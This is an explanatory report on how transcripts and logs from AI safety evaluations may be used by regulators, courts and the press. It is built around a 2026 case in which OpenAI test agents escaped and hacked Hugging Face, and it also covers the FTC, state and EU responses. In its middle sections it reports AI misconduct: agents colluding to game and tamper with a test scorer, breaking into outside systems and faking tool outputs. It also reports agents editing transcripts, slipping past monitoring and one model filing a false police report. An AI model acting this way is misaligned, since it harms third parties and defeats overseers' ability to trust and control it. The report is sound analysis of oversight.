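# How statements and transcripts from AI safety evaluations may be used

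## What do safety evaluations record, and who might want the records?

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the safeguards around it hold. Some evaluations grade a model's answers to questions. Others give tasks to an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and picks its own next step. The company that trained the model (the developer) runs many evaluations itself, and contractors, independent non-profits and government institutes run others.

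All of these evaluations leave records, and in 2026 people who had no part in the testing began to want them. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, later sent OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic binding demands for information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). California then sued too, relying partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

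A test record may be the best evidence anyone has of what went wrong. But a company that expects its test results to be used against it in court has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. How much this concern matters depends on what the records contain, who has them, and what each holder may legally do with them.

### What a test leaves behind

The rawest record is the transcript, the logged sequence of inputs, model outputs, written reasoning and tool actions in one test run. Anything the model writes in a transcript, including about itself or its reasons, is a model statement. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, the non-profit evaluator METR and several other bodies, uses the wider word "log" for any record that the use of an AI system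 generates. Its list includes the instructions and messages given to the model, the model's responses, its chain of thought (reasoning that it writes out on the way to an answer), its tool calls and their results, timestamps, error codes, task descriptions and scores.

AISI's testing software, Inspect, gives an idea of what one log file holds. UK AISI's *Log Files*, a page of the software's documentation, lists the task, the model, the settings, each test item with its input, output and score, the overall results and any errors. A file can run to several gigabytes. Some of the defaults matter to anyone who later treats such a file as evidence:

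- Inspect keeps the raw traffic with the model's server only for the first few calls and for calls that fail, unless the evaluator asks for all of it.
- An interrupted run still leaves a log, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one.
- Evaluators can edit a log afterwards, for example to correct a score after reading the run by hand. The software offers functions that keep an audit trail of such edits, but the documentation also shows how to open a log in code, alter it and save it to the same place. An opposing lawyer would want to know which of these somebody had done.

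People then make further records from the raw ones. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, the team assembled 1,247 transcripts of agents attempting hacking challenges, after dropping empty and incomplete runs. The researchers read a sample by hand and found agents that had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then wrote a keyword search for refusals, but it missed some clear ones because models word their refusals in different ways. Such filters, searches, reading notes and second-round scores are all part of the evaluation record, and critics may later attack the choices behind them.

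Reports come last, often in more than one version. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from what the evaluators published, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

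Some layering of this sort is probably unavoidable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. The cost is that a short report can lose exactly what a later investigator needs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn of pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no actual harm, even where it exposed an important weakness. (A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident and did not.)

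Even a complete set of transcripts has limits, because a transcript shows what happened in one run but not how often the same thing would happen again. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigator also needs to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data.

### Who holds the records

Where the records end up depends a good deal on who the evaluator is. The usual pattern is below, but there may be many exceptions. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers grant deep access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

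| Evaluator | Transcripts and tool logs | Notes and scores | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer, which chooses what to publish |
| Contractor | Contractor and developer, as the contract provides | Contractor, often with a copy for the developer | Developer; the contractor may need approval to publish |
| Independent body, testing from outside | The body; the developer may have a second copy | The body | The body and the developer |
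| Independent body, working inside the developer | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Developer and the body |
| Government institute | The institute; the developer may have a second copy | The institute | The institute, normally shared with the developer |

The second copy arises because outside evaluators commonly use a model through an interface that the developer hosts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this could let the developer see everything the evaluator does, and that evaluators mostly have to trust a developer's word that it keeps no logs. Evaluators and institutes also keep their own files. METR (2026) announced in August that it had scanned its evaluations for agents hacking third parties and found no evidence of any, which it could hardly have done without records of past runs. The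 AISI-led log-analysis guide used transcripts from a standing archive.

In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outsiders work on the developer's premises. Reuters reports that the researchers in the OpenAI monitoring review used devices that OpenAI issued and that "never left the premises". Charnock and colleagues describe agreements that could restrict off-site copies and set rules for storing, deleting or escrowing the evaluators' notes. A subpoena to such an evaluator might therefore produce few records. This could matter soon, since CBS News, citing Axios, says that the FTC will also send subpoenas to unnamed third-party organisations.

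A transcript can contain secrets belonging to both the model's developer and the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, which exists when each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The developer's secrets include its training methods and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator's secrets are its test questions and scoring methods, which lose their value if they leak into training data or if a developer tunes a model to them. A court order to hand over a transcript may therefore harm someone who is not a party to the dispute.

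### Who would ask, and what they would want to prove

In a hypothetical case, an independent evaluator gives a developer's agent a hacking exercise. The exercise should have no internet connection, but somebody has misconfigured it. The agent enters an outside firm's server and writes in its reasoning that it knew this was not allowed. The evaluator later finds the passage and tells the developer. Charnock and colleagues recount a similar configuration error, in which machines in Anthropic's cybersecurity testing had live internet access by mistake and models compromised the production systems of three organisations.

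A regulator might want the transcript to enforce the law, either by penalising a breach or by getting an order to stop it. It would try to prove that the developer broke a legal duty, perhaps by failing to take precautions against a danger it knew about, or by telling the public that its tests were safer than they were. The developer's emails about earlier near misses might prove more than the agent's remark, however striking the remark is, because the legal question is how the company behaved.

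The same regulator might want the same transcript for a regulatory decision, such as placing the model in a higher risk class or attaching conditions to its release, even if nobody had done anything wrong. The regulator would want to know what the model can do and how likely it is to repeat the behavior, so it would care less about one alarming run than about all the other runs, including those in which nothing happened. Some evaluations are done partly to inform such decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations.

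The injured firm wants to recover its loss through a civil claim. It must first tie the intrusion to this agent and this test, and timestamps and tool logs are better evidence of that than any confession. It would then probably have to show carelessness, which makes the configuration notes and whoever wrote them relevant. The writer might be the evaluator, so the body that made and holds the record could become a defendant.

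A rival developer would want the transcript to help it compete. It could study the transcript to learn how the other company's safeguards work, or show the damaging passage to customers who are choosing between the two products. Bucknall and colleagues explain that details of safeguards help people get around them, and that knowing how to build robust safeguards is valuable because they make a model easier to deploy. Reuters reports that developers worry evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to competitors.

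A journalist would want the records to show what happened and whether the developer's public account left anything out, not to win a case. Once she publishes a passage, the regulator, the firm and the rival can all read it without having to request it. If a government institute had run the test, the request might go to the government instead, where outsiders also meet resistance. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a suit against US agencies amid criticism that they reveal very little about how they test frontier models.

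### Secrecy, limits on use, immunity and privilege

Developers who worry about these requests often ask for "confidentiality", and that word can cover several quite different protections.

Confidentiality in the strict sense limits who may see a record. It usually comes from a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement between developer and evaluator. A use restriction limits what someone who already holds the record lawfully may do with it. In the server case, a government institute might receive the full transcript on terms that let it study the agent's behaviour but forbid it to pass the file to an enforcement agency.

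Use immunity is a promise not to use a disclosure against the person who made it. Suppose the developer reports the break-in to a regulator under such a promise. The regulator may not put the report in evidence but can still prove the break-in from other evidence, such as the outside firm's server logs. If the regulator looked at those logs only because the report mentioned them, lawyers call that derivative use. A promise that permits derivative use protects the developer much less than one that forbids it, and a promise that doesn't address it can lead to a dispute later.

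Privilege is a legal right to withhold a communication or document from an opponent or a court. The most familiar kind, lawyer-client privilege, covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. A memo from the developer's lawyer about the break-in could qualify, but later attaching the transcript to an email to that lawyer generally would not make the transcript privileged. Showing a privileged document to an outsider can forfeit the protection, which may be one reason developers withhold such material even from evaluators they otherwise trust. Anthropic gives METR staff access much like that of its own risk-assessment teams but withholds legally privileged information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

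A transcript can be kept from the public and still be used in court. Even if the developer and the evaluator have signed a strict non-disclosure agreement and neither has shown the server transcript to anyone, the injured firm can sue and demand it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant material. The agreement does not by itself defeat the demand. Charnock and colleagues caution that documents such as incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer has shared them, and they suggest that the parties agree in advance to seek protective orders. A protective order can keep the transcript from the public while leaving it in the case, so the developer may still lose because of the agent's remark.

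The evaluator might instead publish a full report of the break-in, with the remark quoted on the first page, in a country whose law bars such reports as evidence in suits for damages. Everybody could read the report, including the judge, but the injured firm would still have to prove its case from its own server logs, from witnesses, or, if the ban covers only the report, from the raw transcript. US law treats the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes among other things, in much this way.

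## How did investigators use evaluation records in 2026?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to a letter from state attorneys general that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's discovery to 20 July and its public disclosure to 21 July.

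Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack from its own records, and in its interim report it counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. But it couldn't tell from those records what the agents were trying to achieve or what tasks OpenAI had set them. That information was in the transcripts, which OpenAI held. Over the next three months OpenAI volunteered some of its records, and state and federal authorities began to demand others.

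### What OpenAI gave METR

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR into its offices. METR reports that they spent six days there in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI twice let them return to look at more data and run more experiments, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought and arranged conversations with staff.

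METR took no payment, but it ran its analysis on OpenAI's models at OpenAI's expense. The same readers cite METR's estimate that this would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. One of them argues that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and could decline to invite METR again. METR did depend on OpenAI in these ways, but it still published a great deal that embarrassed the company.

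The report's narrow scope is probably the bigger problem. OpenAI asked METR to analyze only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI had described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. METR examined neither. Its report also excludes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A court would need to consider several of these to decide whether OpenAI had been careless. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

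METR concluded that about 1,200 of the agents, in test environments meant to be separate, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. It also concluded that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. METR read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get shared infrastructure and login details, or solutions to particular tasks.

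This changed the account somewhat. The attorneys general had written on 3 August that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. That was the usual explanation at the time, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also gives it. A plaintiff who built a case on that explanation might find that the best available evidence supports a different one.

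### What METR could not check

In more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7% of the set, an agent had deliberately faked the logged output of a tool. Agents also tried to edit their transcripts after the fact, but METR saw no case in which they altered the original source. The fakes METR saw were all easy-to-notice tests of the technique, so the software firm noze goes too far when it heads one part of its summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, "The transcript is not evidence". Still, anyone relying on a single transcript from this set should compare it with another record, such as the messages on the board.

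The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the three investigators, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

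In one example, from a footnote that the LessWrong readers quote, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode for METR didn't make it clear that this was deceptive. A second model, which METR used to check the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. METR found no sign that either model had intentionally played down the deception.

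An opposing lawyer could more easily challenge METR's statements about how common a behaviour was than the passages it quotes. Anybody with the transcript can check the quotations, but the statements about frequency depend partly on summaries by a model known to be biased in the agents' favour.

METR also could not run the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how often it would do the same thing again.

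OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR had not seen it in advance and confirmed none of its claims. OpenAI's report covers the whole two-month episode, though in less depth. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from its own employees.

OpenAI volunteered some damaging facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced behaviour that contributed to the incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some were rewarded afterwards. One agent used a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got the reward. A plaintiff could use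 this to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

### How the states turned disclosures into demands

Before the breach, a coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI and had requested information on a wide range of topics in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The breach gave them a much more specific subject to ask about.

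On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure, fifteen attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the legal term for destroying evidence. Beyond the breach itself, the categories include current and past evaluations of the same general kind, earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model, policies for keeping evaluations safe, and staff complaints about the safeguards around testing.

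Much of the wording used by the fifteen states' attorneys general comes from OpenAI. The company had explained in its disclosure that the evaluation prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The attorneys general quoted that phrase to define which tests they meant, and used it again when they asked OpenAI to stop all such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

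The two sides also disagreed about why it mattered that OpenAI had run the models without the safeguards it puts on its products. In its technical report, the company treats this as a reason why the episode doesn't reflect its production systems. The attorneys general treated it as part of the misconduct, and quoted a commentator who had summed it up as "no guardrails".

The letter also drew on sources other than OpenAI and Hugging Face. The attorneys general cited press reports that an agent had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, that earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from many simultaneous evaluations. People familiar with the company had told reporters at least some of this.

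In a preservation request, an authority asks a company to keep records, not to hand them over. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, went further in late August. Its attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident the same week the company and METR published their reports, according to Axios. This seems to be the first publicly reported order to produce records about the breach.

### The FTC investigation and the order to report incidents

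On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). They report that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident therefore probably didn't cause the investigation, though such incidents have since become a large part of it. Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action over out-of-control agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

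The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. It isn't clear which logs or whose reviews he meant. OpenAI describes the same models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and METR's account of agents scheming to beat the scorer is closer to OpenAI's view than to Ferguson's.

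The disagreement may come from two meanings of "instructions". OpenAI told its agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a test program, but there is no sign that anybody told them to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson has suggested holding developers responsible for the damage when a cybersecurity test they give their agents leads to a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If the agents were only following instructions, it is easy to hold the company that gave them responsible. If they departed from their task, a court would have to ask whether the company took reasonable care to contain them. The August reports also contain plenty of material on that question.

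In early October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder in July. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had also tried to fill in visa applications on the State Department's website. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions attempts to get into sites at several levels of government. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to give notice in some cases.

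The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force that Ferguson co-chairs. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, it called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. A month earlier, a member of Congress had complained to reporters that such reporting was still voluntary. Coverage of the announcement mentions no statute supporting the mandate and no penalty for noncompliance, so its legal force is uncertain.

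If the notices go to the task force, a company will be reporting its incidents to a body whose co-chair also runs the FTC, the agency investigating it. There are no reports of any limit on how the FTC may use a notice it receives this way.

On 14 October, the week after that announcement, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas and legally require the recipient to provide documents or testimony. Each is more than 50 pages long. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, says the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

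The FTC's powers help explain why the marketing materials are relevant. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no general power to punish unsafe research. If incident files show that a company knew of a danger but told customers otherwise in its advertising, the FTC may have grounds for a deception case. It could also argue that weak safeguards were unfair in themselves, as it has done with companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. The agency's confidentiality rules determine what it may disclose or pass on from the files it receives.

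The FTC has said that the investigation includes METR, but METR's role is unclear. METR may be among the outside organisations due to receive demands later. As of 4 November, no public report shows that it has received one or that the FTC suspects it of wrongdoing. The FTC may see METR only as a witness, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to analyse incidents. The FTC might also want records of METR's wider work. According to The Decoder, that work includes a risk report documenting dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

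After seeking documents, the FTC demanded testimony on 26 October from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesperson confirmed the demand and said people at other AI companies had received similar ones, but would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. On the same day, Anthropic publicly filed for a stock-market listing and told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had not taken either company to court or given dates for the testimony, according to Infobae.

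### The state suits of October

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under state consumer-protection laws, each in their own state's courts. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) and TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* both list these eight. Counts of nine probably include Florida, which filed on 1 June, before the breach, according to the stamp on Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). California's suit over hacking risks is separate. All of the eight except Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter.

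The suits are mostly about ChatGPT and its users. Arkansas's complaint, filed in Faulkner County, alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide and self-harm, fed delusions, gave bad medical advice and helped people plan violence. It also alleges that OpenAI knew of these risks while it sold the product as safe and suitable for teenagers. A second set of claims concerns children's data. Proving these claims doesn't require safety tests, although internal tests might help show what OpenAI knew.

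A smaller part of the complaint rests on test behaviour that OpenAI disclosed. According to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026), the state cites cases this year in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test setups, including the one at Hugging Face. This part seems to matter most for the remedy. Arkansas wants penalties of $10,000 per violation, with more where the victim was older or disabled, and repayment to users. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Models that can improve themselves would be banned until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. TheWrap describes Arkansas as the only one of the eight to seek such limits.

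The Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, used the disclosures more aggressively. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "recently admitted to a torrent of instances" in which models developed dangerous strategies and sometimes carried them out. His list includes hacking into other companies, coordinating to lie to human users, and models writing themselves new instructions in which they no longer answer to "corporations or governments". The last item is a model statement, which reached a consumer-fraud complaint through OpenAI's own disclosure.

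This has a weakness as a consumer claim, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that customers couldn't use and that ran without the protections they get. Its behaviour doesn't show that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers in Kansas. Kansas would need to show something more, for instance that OpenAI presented itself to the public as careful while knowing that it could not contain its own tests. Idaho makes a similar argument, that OpenAI gained people's trust and business by misleading them into believing it was a responsible actor.

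Iowa relied on evidence from customers' use of ChatGPT rather than from tests. According to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026), its petition cites lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged a child to commit suicide, or told a teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Iowa's attorney general also led the August letter on the breach, so her office presumably knew the test material well and could still bring a case without it.

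### Has anyone disclosed less since?

Sorting the 2026 evidence by how investigators got it is useful because a developer that fears lawsuits can most easily cut back on the records it volunteers.

| Episode | Volunteered by the developer | Compelled by an authority | Found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's July disclosure, conference talk and technical report; transcripts for METR | Documents under Alabama's subpoena | Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion; METR's reading of the transcripts; press reports of earlier warnings |
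| FTC investigation | None reported | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic; testimony from Anthropic executives | None reported |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | The false murder report | Nothing at the time; notice of later incidents under the new mandate | Visa forms, as the press reported them; who noticed them first is unclear |
| State suits of 14 October | Test escapes cited by Arkansas and Kansas | None reported as a source for the complaints | Families' accounts of harm from ChatGPT |

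Very little of what authorities have demanded, as listed in the table, has become public. Most of what the public knows about why the agents acted as they did still comes from the table's first column or from METR's work on transcripts that OpenAI chose to hand over.

No public evidence shows that developers or evaluators have disclosed less because of the investigations or lawsuits. There is some evidence against such an effect. Anthropic made its October disclosure after the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating the company. According to Stan, an OpenAI spokesperson said on the day the eight states sued that the company would continue to share details of cases in which its AI misbehaved.

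OpenAI published its technical report three weeks after the attorneys general had written and in the week of Alabama's subpoena. The report contains no verbatim reasoning, but keeping the agents' words out of court was probably not the main reason. METR's report, published the same day, quoted the agents extensively, and OpenAI let those quotations stand although it had the chance to redact them.

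These facts don't settle much, because only a few weeks separate the suits from the latest news, and outsiders can't tell which tests companies didn't run or which notes they didn't write. Later disclosures are also hard to interpret, because a company that reports an incident in November may be complying with the White House's new reporting mandate rather than volunteering the information.

The public summary of the monitoring review contains less than METR's August report. METR and Redwood released the summary on 22 October under tighter redaction terms than in some of their previous evaluations. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August, well before the FTC confirmed its investigation, and no public account links the redaction terms to a legal threat. According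 to Reuters, both organisations said publicly that they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

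## What may European and UK authorities do with evaluation results?

The European Commission can use the results of a safety evaluation to fine a developer, whether the developer handed them over or the Commission ran the evaluation itself. This power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office applies the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The UK's AISI tests the same kind of model but can't fine anyone.

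### What the Commission has asked developers

Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their hacking incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

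The first binding requests for information followed on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

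Virkkunen spoke about the requests again in Dublin in mid-October. She was probably describing the August requests, not a new round, because she listed the same subjects as in August (security, external evaluation and monitoring). Several outlets nevertheless treated her remarks as the start of an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

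The AI Office seems to have asked about the incidents themselves on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests, and she mentioned formal investigations only as a possibility.

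### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The difficulty is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a closed test has met real-world conditions, but the Act's rules on such testing deal with trials that a developer plans in advance and submits to an authority for approval, so they fit an accident badly.

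A Commission official has given another reason the exclusion may not apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This would be a sensible rule, but it's hard to find in the text. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in doesn't count as supplying it. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale when it escaped. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so OpenAI has a serious argument that it hadn't placed that model on the market.

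The timing could also help OpenAI. The break-in happened in July 2026, when the company already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission might reply that the failings behind the break-in, such as weak monitoring, continued into August. No court has yet ruled on either question.

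Even if the lawyers are right about Article 2(8), test results could still become evidence later. The exclusion frees a developer from the Act's duties while it tests an unreleased model. Once the model is on the market, the developer must keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results, and the Commission can request it.

### What the AI Office receives without asking

The AI Office gets some evaluation results through the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it, and Punto Informatico lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them. When a signatory releases one of its most advanced models, it sends the AI Office a model report, which describes how the developer evaluated the model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report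 generally also includes any available reports from the external evaluators that the Code requires, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office can therefore receive an outside evaluator's findings even if the evaluator never contacts it.

Signatories also report serious incidents, with deadlines for the first report that range from two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Not every escape will count as a serious incident, because the Act defines the term by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. If the agent in the hypothetical server case only looked around and left, the developer might decide in good faith that this near miss falls below the threshold, and the AI Office might disagree after learning of it from the press.

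Signing the Code may reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. But the provision on fines does not grant immunity to a developer that reports its own incident.

### From a request to a fine

If the developer in the server case was already selling the model in the EU, it is much harder to argue that the Act doesn't apply.

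The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The server transcript could count as either. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for mistakes.

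Article 91 covers only the developer. If an independent evaluator had run the test and held the only copy of the transcript, the Commission could ask the evaluator for help but could not compel it under this article.

If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits this either to assess whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose across the EU. In the server case, the AI Office might recreate the faulty set-up and count how often the agent breaks out.

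In July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand extensive access, including to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track what the Commission does with the model, which could leave the Commission with the only full transcript.

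The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months, so some of the most experienced testers of frontier models may have trouble qualifying.

The European Commission can use these results to support a fine. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. A configuration file showing the open internet connection, or a record of an earlier escape from the same set-up, might be strong evidence of intent or negligence.

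A developer can also be fined for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request or giving a wrong or incomplete answer. This may be the more immediate risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Virkkunen is right that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have done, a company asked to count its incidents could easily leave some out. It would then have to show that it had searched its records with reasonable care.

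Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or for access to a model restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. The implementing rules evidently treat these requests as steps that could lead to a fine.

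The Commission can also act before it opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. For a developer about to release its main product of the year, this could cost more than the fine.

### Must the Commission keep to its stated purpose?

Under EU competition law, the European Commission may use information it collects in investigations of cartels and monopolies only for the purpose for which it acquired it (Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003). There are exceptions for exchanges with national competition authorities and courts.

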